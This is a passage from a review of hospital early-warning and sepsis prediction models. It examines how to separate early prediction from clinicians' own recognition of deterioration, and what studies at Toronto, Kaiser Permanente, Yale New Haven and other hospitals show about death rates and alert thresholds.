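A newer version of Epic's model did much better on this test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covered 227,091 stays in four American health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. According to Yang and colleagues, the AUROCs fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers stopped counting scores at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. The newer model uses gradient boosting, and each hospital trains it on its own data. Its inputs include nursing assessments and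 drug administration, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. A model can therefore use records of staff behaviour and still be accurate before doctors start treatment. The test does not show whether the model is accurate before a nurse becomes worried, because a worried nurse may make extra checks before the first order. The model also had low precision and raised many alerts.

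No one appears to have run the same test on the main ward deterioration models, so it is unclear how much of eCART's or HAVEN's lead over NEWS would remain. NEWS also depends on staff judgement, since it gives points for supplemental oxygen.

### Making one nurse's concern visible to the team

The developers of CONCERN accept that the nurse already knows the patient is at risk, but argue that the rest of the team often does not. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, note that nurses often recognise deterioration by intuition rather than from routine vital signs. The nurses' evidence ends up in comments that colleagues rarely open. A red icon on the patient list shows the risk to every doctor without adding paperwork, unlike a form on which nurses rate their own worry.

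On this view, a low score on the sepsis test would not count against CONCERN, because the model only needs to get a doctor to the bedside sooner, which it can do without adding to what the nurse already knows. Only a trial of patient outcomes can test whether it does, and the CONCERN trial supports this. Deaths fell and transfers to intensive care rose, as one would expect if doctors were acting earlier.

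The trial compared usual care with a package that included the CONCERN score as well as presentations, posters and pocket cards explaining the score and its display, so it cannot show that the nurses' concern produced the benefit. An icon based on NEWS, or a button for nurses to press when worried, might have worked as well. A trial comparing CONCERN with either would show whether the model is worth its complexity.

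Staff may also change their habits once they know what the model counts. A nurse who wants a doctor to come could make more entries to turn the icon red, and if a hospital cut back on paperwork, sick patients could look safe. The developers had planned for this by allowing a new version every three months, but after an interim analysis in the first health system they kept the same version throughout. In earlier simulations with 17 nurses and 6 doctors, some participants pointed out that nurses often enter several readings at once, well after taking them. The model would then detect their concern late.

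### Separating early warning from late recognition

The simplest test is to discard everything after the first clinical response, as Kamran and colleagues did. The result depends on which response the researchers choose. The AUROC of Epic's early sepsis model was 0.61 if they stopped at the first order for fluids but 0.53 if they stopped at the first blood culture. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test with several plausible cut-offs. They also warn that an earlier cut-off changes which patients and hours remain, so the fall in AUROC does not measure how much the model depends on clinicians' actions.

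The second test measures lead time to the first response instead of to the event. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the usual definition of sepsis. An alert 5 hours before that point would therefore come, on average, 2 hours after these clinicians would have begun treatment.

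Yang and colleagues add a third reference point, the time when the change first became recognisable. Reviewers read the record as it stood at successive times, without knowing what happened later, and judge whether the patient is still on the expected course. Suppose they see nothing wrong at 6 a.m. but a clear change at noon. The doctor orders blood cultures at 5 p.m., and the patient goes to intensive care at 11 p.m.

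| Model's first alert | Time before transfer | Time before the doctor's order | What the alert achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a.m. | 18 hours | 12 hours | A forecast, before the change was recognisable |
| 2 p.m. | 9 hours | 3 hours | Recognition before the doctor |
| 7 p.m. | 4 hours | −2 hours | Nothing new |

A conventional study would count all three alerts as correct and early. If the model had raised its alert at 9 a.m., the reviewers could not say whether the change was already recognisable. The software has to run silently during such a test, because a visible alert could prompt the order. Reviewing records this way is slow, so it suits a sample of patients that should include some who never deteriorated. Asking doctors and nurses for their own forecasts at the same moments would test more directly whether the model adds anything.

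The choice of response matters even more for CONCERN. Its scores depend on what nurses do, so it can hardly warn of deterioration before the nurse notices it. The useful measure is the time from its first red score to the first action by a doctor, but the Vanderbilt study and the 2021 CONCERN analysis both measured time to the recorded event.

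## Toronto, Kaiser Permanente and other deployments: whether better prediction means fewer deaths

Researchers at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto asked doctors and nurses for their own forecasts before the hospital turned on its deterioration model, CHARTWatch. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, trained a recurrent neural network similar to CHARTWatch on 22,361 stays in general medicine. Every six hours the network estimated a patient's risk of dying or going to intensive care. Staff had said they would accept at most two false alarms for each true one, so the researchers set the threshold for a precision of 30 per cent per stay.

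On weekdays between April and August 2019, a research assistant asked 172 doctors and nurses which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care before leaving hospital. Their predictions covered 960 stays. The researchers picked one prediction at random from each stay and compared it with the model's highest risk estimate from the previous 48 hours.

| Who expected the patient to deteriorate | Patients | Died or went to intensive care |
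|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | 60% |
| Only the model | 23 | 35% |
| Only the doctor or nurse | 54 | 27% |
| Neither | 872 | 3.7% |

Staff alone identified about 33 per cent of the deteriorations, the model alone 25 per cent, and the two combined 49 per cent, still with only two false alarms for each true one. The model therefore improved detection, especially of transfers to intensive care, but doctors were better at predicting deaths. Neither staff nor the model had flagged the patient in about 32 of the 61 deteriorations.

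The AUROC was 0.77 for the model, 0.64 for staff and 0.60 for NEWS, but staff could only answer yes or no, which lowers their AUROC. The model would have scored about 0.61 if judged only on whether it raised an alert. The F1 scores, which are a fairer summary, were 0.32 for the model, 0.33 for staff and 0.12 for NEWS. Staff were not asked for forecasts at night or at weekends, when they might forecast less well.

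### Deaths in Toronto

Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) evaluated CHARTWatch in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*. They compared 4,023 general medicine patients from the 19 months after its introduction with 9,626 from a 43-month period before it. The death rate among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1 to 1.6 per cent. Unity Health Toronto, the hospital's parent organisation, described this as a significant reduction of 26 per cent in its release *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024). The relative risk calculated from the two rates is about 0.76, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 1.00, so the reduction is of borderline statistical significance.

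The patients may also have been less ill in the later period. According to the release, 17 per cent of patients became high-risk before CHARTWatch and 12 per cent afterwards, a 30 per cent fall, which is larger than the fall in deaths. The high-risk alert cannot have reduced the share of high-risk patients, because it goes out only when a patient becomes high-risk, although staff might have acted on lower scores.

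The alerts ran from late 2020 to mid-2022, according to *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*, so the pandemic could have changed who came to hospital. To allow for such changes, the researchers also followed 8,470 patients in specialist medical units that had no alerts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, classes this as a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in the specialist units from the change in general medicine to estimate the effect of the alerts. Unity Health Toronto reports no death rates for the specialist units, so its 26 per cent fall in deaths is the figure before any subtraction. Verma and three colleagues invented a similar warning system, which the start-up Signal1 acquired.

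### Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor

The largest evaluation took place at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, an insurer that runs 21 hospitals. Its Advance Alert Monitor is a logistic regression that recalculates the risk of deterioration every hour from vital signs, blood results, long-term illness and length of stay. It sends an alert when the risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8 per cent, about once a day for every 35 patients. The model has an AUROC of 0.82 and a recall of 49 per cent, so it is not unusually accurate.

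Escobar (2020), *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied 19 hospitals that adopted the alert system one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. Of 548,838 ward stays, 43,949 reached the alert threshold. In 15,487 of these, the hospital was already using the system and staff responded to the alerts. The other 28,462 were at hospitals that had not yet adopted it, including stays from the year before the first hospital did, and those patients received usual care without staff seeing an alert.

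| Outcome | With alerts | Without alerts | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| Intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) |
| Alive, at home and not readmitted at 30 days | 66.3% | 62.5% | 1.04 (1.02–1.06) |

The percentages are unadjusted, and those for intensive care cover the whole stay instead of 30 days. After adjustment, the death rate fell by 3.8 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 26 patients flagged. The death rate was lower in all 19 hospitals after alerts began.

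This result is more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison because the analysis adjusted for differences between hospitals and for trends over time, and the two groups had almost the same average severity score on admission. The analysis also included deaths within 30 days, which addresses a weakness of the New Jersey study of Epic's index, where dying patients might have moved to hospices. At Kaiser, deaths in hospital and deaths within 30 days both fell by 4.6 percentage points before adjustment, so the deaths did not just move elsewhere.

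The order in which hospitals started using the alerts was mostly not random. The three with the most expected deteriorations went first, in random order, and the other 16 followed a schedule based on geography and on when the implementation teams were free. The results are also slightly biased in favor of the alerts, because the researchers counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors, and every hospital had the alerts by February 2019, the last month of the study. This would have affected about 1,000 patients. Even if half of their deaths went uncounted, correcting the bias would narrow the 4.6-point gap by only about half a point.

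It is unclear how the alerts could have worked. Escobar's team found no clinically significant differences between the groups in vital-sign measurements, treatments or decisions about resuscitation. Doctors may have given the same treatments sooner, but the team could not check this because it did not know exactly when staff had acted. The hospitals may instead have improved for other reasons, and the team accepts that a broad change in culture could explain the result.

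The paper estimates that the programme avoided 520 deaths a year, but its rate of 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 ward stays, multiplied by about 153,000 stays a year, gives about 460. The higher figure seems to include patients admitted directly to intensive care, who were not eligible for alerts. Both figures are for a year with the programme running in every hospital, which was not the case for most of the study.

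### eCART in two health systems

Winslow, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of a Machine Learning Early Warning Score on Hospital Mortality*, studied an earlier version of eCART in four American hospitals. They compared the same ten months in two consecutive years. In the first year the software calculated scores that staff could not see, and in the second staff saw and acted on them. Among patients with raised scores, deaths fell from 13.9 to 8.8 per cent, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.60 (0.52 to 0.71).

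This is the largest effect of any of these programmes, but another of the study's results gives reason to doubt that the alerts caused it. Deaths also fell among patients whose scores never rose high enough to trigger a response, from 0.49 to 0.26 per cent (adjusted odds ratio 0.53, 0.41 to 0.74). The alerts should have done little for these patients, yet their odds of death fell by slightly more than those of patients who did trigger a response. Something else probably lowered deaths across the hospitals, and if it lowered the odds by the same proportion in both groups, it could account for the whole effect.

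The published death rates also imply that the share of flagged patients who were high-risk fell from about 50 per cent in the first year to 43 per cent in the second. With the first year's mix, the second year's death rate would have been 9.9 per cent instead of 8.8, so about a fifth of the fall came from a larger share of milder cases. Staff did respond faster, though, and high-risk patients reached intensive care a median of 13.6 hours sooner, according to Kasarabada and Lantry (2022) in *Concise Critical Appraisal*.

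Yale New Haven's hospitals had found no clear benefit from two earlier scores, and adopted eCART after the six-score comparison. Edelson and colleagues compared the 12 months before its introduction with 12 months after it, excluding a three-month settling-in period at each of the seven hospitals. Among patients whose score stayed at 93 or above for at least an hour, mortality fell from 12.1 to 10.3 per cent, a relative risk of 0.85 (0.80 to 0.91), and the average stay fell from 11.3 to 10.2 days.

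But the flagged group grew from 15.6 to 17.5 per cent of patients, and deaths among the unflagged rose from 0.18 to 0.22 per cent. Counting everyone on the wards avoids the problem of who crossed the threshold:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All ward stays | 92,394 | 85,796 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | about 1,743 | about 1,543 |
| Deaths among other patients | about 140 | about 156 |
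| Deaths as a share of all ward stays | 2.04% | 1.98% |

The overall death rate hardly changed, and chance could easily explain a difference this small. At the earlier rate, about 50 more patients would have died in the second period, far fewer than the 270 deaths that the researchers say the programme avoided. The two estimates can both be right if patients were sicker in the second year, which would also explain why more of them reached 93. But closer monitoring could also have caused more mild cases to reach 93, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The analysis did not adjust for differences between patients.

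### Mount Sinai and a Virginia heart ward

Studies that compare wards over the same months are less likely to mistake changes over time for an effect of the alerts. Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York studied 2,740 patients in four medical and surgical units (Medical Economics, 2024). In some units, the software sent alerts to nurses, doctors or the rapid response team. In the others, it produced alerts but did not send them, and staff decided on urgent treatment by the usual criteria. Patients in the units with alerts were 43 per cent more likely to have their care escalated and significantly less likely to die, according to *Machine learning alerts to prevent escalation of care*.

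More escalation shows that staff acted on the alerts, but it doesn't show that patients needed the extra care. The study had only four units and the researchers did not randomize them, so a better doctor or less sick patients in one unit could produce a difference in deaths.

A trial at the University of Virginia was designed to solve this problem by randomizing groups of rooms within one 85-bed heart floor. Its score, CoMET, uses continuous heart monitoring, blood results and vital signs, and updates every 15 minutes. Under the plan in *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021), screens show the score for half the beds and staff discuss it on rounds. The other beds have ordinary heart monitoring where a doctor orders it, and nobody displays, charts or mentions the score. The groups are randomized again every two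 months for 20 months, so neither the season nor the position of a room should favour either side.

But the same nurses and doctors care for both sets of patients. If the display teaches them to notice a certain pattern, they may also notice it in patients whose beds have no display, which would make the score look less useful than it is.

The main outcome also counts emergency transfers to intensive care as bad results, even when they save lives. It measures the hours in the first 21 days that a patient spends free of emergency transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest, emergency intubation, emergency surgery or death. A patient who goes home without an event gets the full 504 hours, one moved to intensive care after 26 hours gets about 25, and one who dies gets none. In the CONCERN trial, deaths fell while transfers rose by a quarter, and this outcome would have counted the additional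 transfers against the score.

### What the control groups received

The next table gives death rates and intervals for the four programmes that have them. The Toronto rates cover all general medicine patients not receiving palliative care, while the others cover only flagged patients. The Toronto interval is the unadjusted one calculated above.

| Programme | Control group | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without | Effect (95% interval) |
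|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARTWatch | Earlier patients, no alerts | 1.6% | 2.1% | Relative risk 0.76 (0.57–1.00) |
| Advance Alert Monitor | Hospitals not yet using it | 15.8% | 20.4% | Relative risk 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| eCART, four hospitals | Previous year, scores hidden | 8.8% | 13.9% | Odds ratio 0.60 (0.52–0.71) |
| eCART, Yale New Haven | Previous 12 months | 10.3% | 12.1% | Relative risk 0.85 (0.80–0.91) |

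None of these studies compared a model with NEWS where staff acted on both. St. Michael's had no early warning system when Verma and colleagues collected their forecasts in 2019, and Kaiser's controls had usual care without alerts. The Mount Sinai study came somewhat closer to this comparison, because its control units used standard criteria for deterioration and the hospital had traditionally relied on MEWS. VITAL-MD, the Korean trial of DeepCARS, will come closer still if its hospitals set the model to raise about as many alerts as their existing systems. At best, the published results show that a model with an organised response is better than no alerts, but not that a hospital already responding well to NEWS would save lives by switching.

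Escobar cites a study by Bedoya and colleagues of a hospital that automated NEWS. Neither deaths nor intensive care admissions changed, doctors and nurses complained of too many alerts, and ward nurses largely ignored the score. The Kaiser programme had dedicated staff to follow up every alert as well as a model, so the difference in results does not show that models succeed where NEWS fails. A more accurate model that nurses ignored would presumably have done no better. A randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues sent automated alerts to a rapid response team. Patients with alerts had shorter stays but no fewer deaths, though the trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study.

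### Why accuracy and benefit can part

Schuler and Liu, two of the researchers in the Kaiser study, worked out what recall and precision can say about lives saved. In Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, they start with a model that scores each patient once. Let *ρ* be the risk of a bad outcome if staff respond, divided by the risk if they do not. If *ρ* is the same for every patient, then

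outcomes prevented = (1 − *ρ*) × true positives

If the response halves the risk, a model with 100 true positives prevents 50 bad outcomes and one with 80 prevents 40. The model with higher recall is better whatever the value of *ρ*. Even if *ρ* varies, alerts cannot prevent more bad outcomes than there are true positives.

The ranking fails when some patients respond to treatment and others do not. Suppose 80 of the first model's 100 true positives are too ill to save, compared with 20 of the second model's 80. If treatment saves half of the rest, the first model prevents 10 deaths and the second prevents 30. This problem arises when a model gains recall mainly by finding patients who are too ill to save.

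Models that score patients repeatedly are also hard to evaluate on old records. Once staff respond to an alert, the patient's later measurements differ from those in the records, so figures calculated from the later records describe something that would not have happened. Schuler and colleagues conclude that recall and precision calculated over every time point do not estimate any useful quantity without very strong assumptions. This applies to most of the observation-level figures for eCART and NEWS. Counting only the first alert in each stay is better, because it gives an upper limit on the outcomes that alerts could prevent and an exact count of the alerts if staff ignore all later ones.

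The formula can also be used to estimate roughly what a hospital gains by replacing NEWS with eCART. At the upper thresholds in the Yale comparison, eCART caught 76.1 per cent of deteriorating patients and NEWS 67.3 per cent. If the response prevented 16 per cent of the deteriorations caught, the same proportion by which deaths fell at Kaiser, eCART would prevent 12.2 of every 100 deteriorations and NEWS 10.8. With deterioration in 4.6 per cent of stays, that is about 6 or 7 fewer deteriorations per 10,000 stays. Even if it randomized individual patients, a trial would need about 1.5 million stays in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, which is probably one reason nobody has run one. At the lower thresholds, the main gain from eCART was that staff had fewer patients to assess, which helps patients only if staff use the time well.

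### From alert to treatment

An alert saves a life only if several things go right after it. The next table illustrates this with invented proportions for a ward with 100 deteriorations.

| Step | Share that passes | Patients left, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The model raises an alert beforehand | 70% | 70 |
| Staff respond in time | 60% | 42 |
| The cause is treatable and staff did not already know | 50% | 21 |
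| Treatment prevents the deterioration | 33% | 7 |

Raising the model's recall from 70 to 80 per cent would prevent one more deterioration, while raising the share of timely responses from 60 to 90 per cent would prevent between three and four more.

An accurate alert may not prevent a death if staff respond late or the patient's treatment is limited. Staff responded within 24 hours to only about half of the patients flagged by DeepCARS at Inha. The Toronto paper cites a sepsis warning system that was associated with fewer deaths only when staff confirmed the alert within three hours, which they did for 38 per cent of alerts. Patients whose alerts were confirmed that quickly may differ from the others, so the association does not prove that faster confirmation prevented deaths. In the Oxford review of HAVEN, 47 of the 134 high-scoring patients already had limits on their treatment. The Toronto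 paper also cites a review of 18 studies of automated alerts, of which only four found significant improvements in outcomes.

### Thresholds when staff are short

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds to the calculation a limit on how many patients even willing staff can see. In its model, an alert makes a visit more likely but not certain, and some patients get a visit without an alert. When there are more requests for visits than places, staff see a random selection of the patients.

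In one example, 100 people each have a 10 per cent chance of requesting a service without an alert and a 60 per cent chance with one. On a ward, a request would be a nurse or doctor deciding that a patient needs a visit. Their true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the algorithm ranks the 100 people perfectly. If it sends alerts for the top 40, there will be 30 requests on average.

- If staff can make 40 visits, ten places go unused. Flagging the top 60 fills them.
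- If staff can make only 10 visits, the 30 requests compete for them, and some visits go to patients with low scores. Flagging only the top 30 works best.

In this example, leaving staff idle does much more harm than flagging slightly too many people. When there is room for 40 visits, flagging 60 people instead of 40 raises the total score of the people seen from 21 to 26. When there is room for only 10, flagging 30 instead of 40 raises the total only from 7.0 to 7.1. Crowding would matter more if the alerts went far beyond what staff could handle.

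The right model and the right threshold therefore both depend on the staff. Chan and colleagues simulated a sepsis system using data from eight New York hospitals. With each model at its own best threshold, one with an AUROC of 0.806 reached up to 22.8 per cent more of the patients who needed help than one with 0.826. This can happen when the two ROC curves cross, as the Rothman Index and NEWS curves do at Yale, because a hospital uses only a small part of either curve. Chan and colleagues propose measuring the area under that part alone. They count the true cases that staff reach, not the patients saved, so their measure doesn't account for whether the cause is treatable.

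A hospital can also set the number of visits by working down a ranked list, as Blythe and colleagues suggested. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes how intensive care doctors there see the 15 patients with the highest scores every day and advise the ward team. Systems that alert when a score crosses a threshold can also send repeat alerts for the same patient. The model that DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, introduced in May 2025 had sent an average of nearly three notifications per flagged stay by mid-April.

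### What staff had to do after an alert

| Programme | Who received the alert | What they were supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| CHARTWatch | The nurse leading the ward team, who told the patient's nurse and doctor | Senior staff assess the patient right away; nurses check every one to two hours |
| Advance Alert Monitor | A nurse working remotely, who called the hospital's rapid response nurse | Review the record, assess the patient, call the doctor; then a rescue protocol, a palliative care consultation or both |
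| eCART, four hospitals | Ward doctors and nurses | High risk: a doctor considers intensive care. Intermediate risk: vital signs every two hours and a call to the doctor |
| eCART, Yale New Haven | Ward nurses and the rapid response team | Follow a standard pathway; managers check each unit's performance and report back |
| CoMET, Virginia | Everyone who could see the screen | If the score rises by 2 or more in three hours, a nurse should assess the patient; no action is compulsory |

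All four programmes with a set response reported fewer deaths among the patients they followed. So did the CONCERN trial, which only showed staff a coloured icon, so a compulsory response may not be necessary. If the programmes worked, they seem to have worked in different ways. At the four eCART hospitals, transfers to intensive care rose, and the researchers credit earlier and more frequent transfer for the fall in deaths. At Kaiser, transfers fell, and patients were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care. At Stanford, escalations fell but deaths hardly changed.

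Kaiser's arrangement protects ward staff best, because they hear about an alert only after another nurse has reviewed the patient's record. It is also the hardest to copy. The remote nurses served 21 hospitals, which shared the cost. Each hospital also had rapid response nurses on duty day and night who had no patients of their own. Escobar doubts that many hospitals could do the same.
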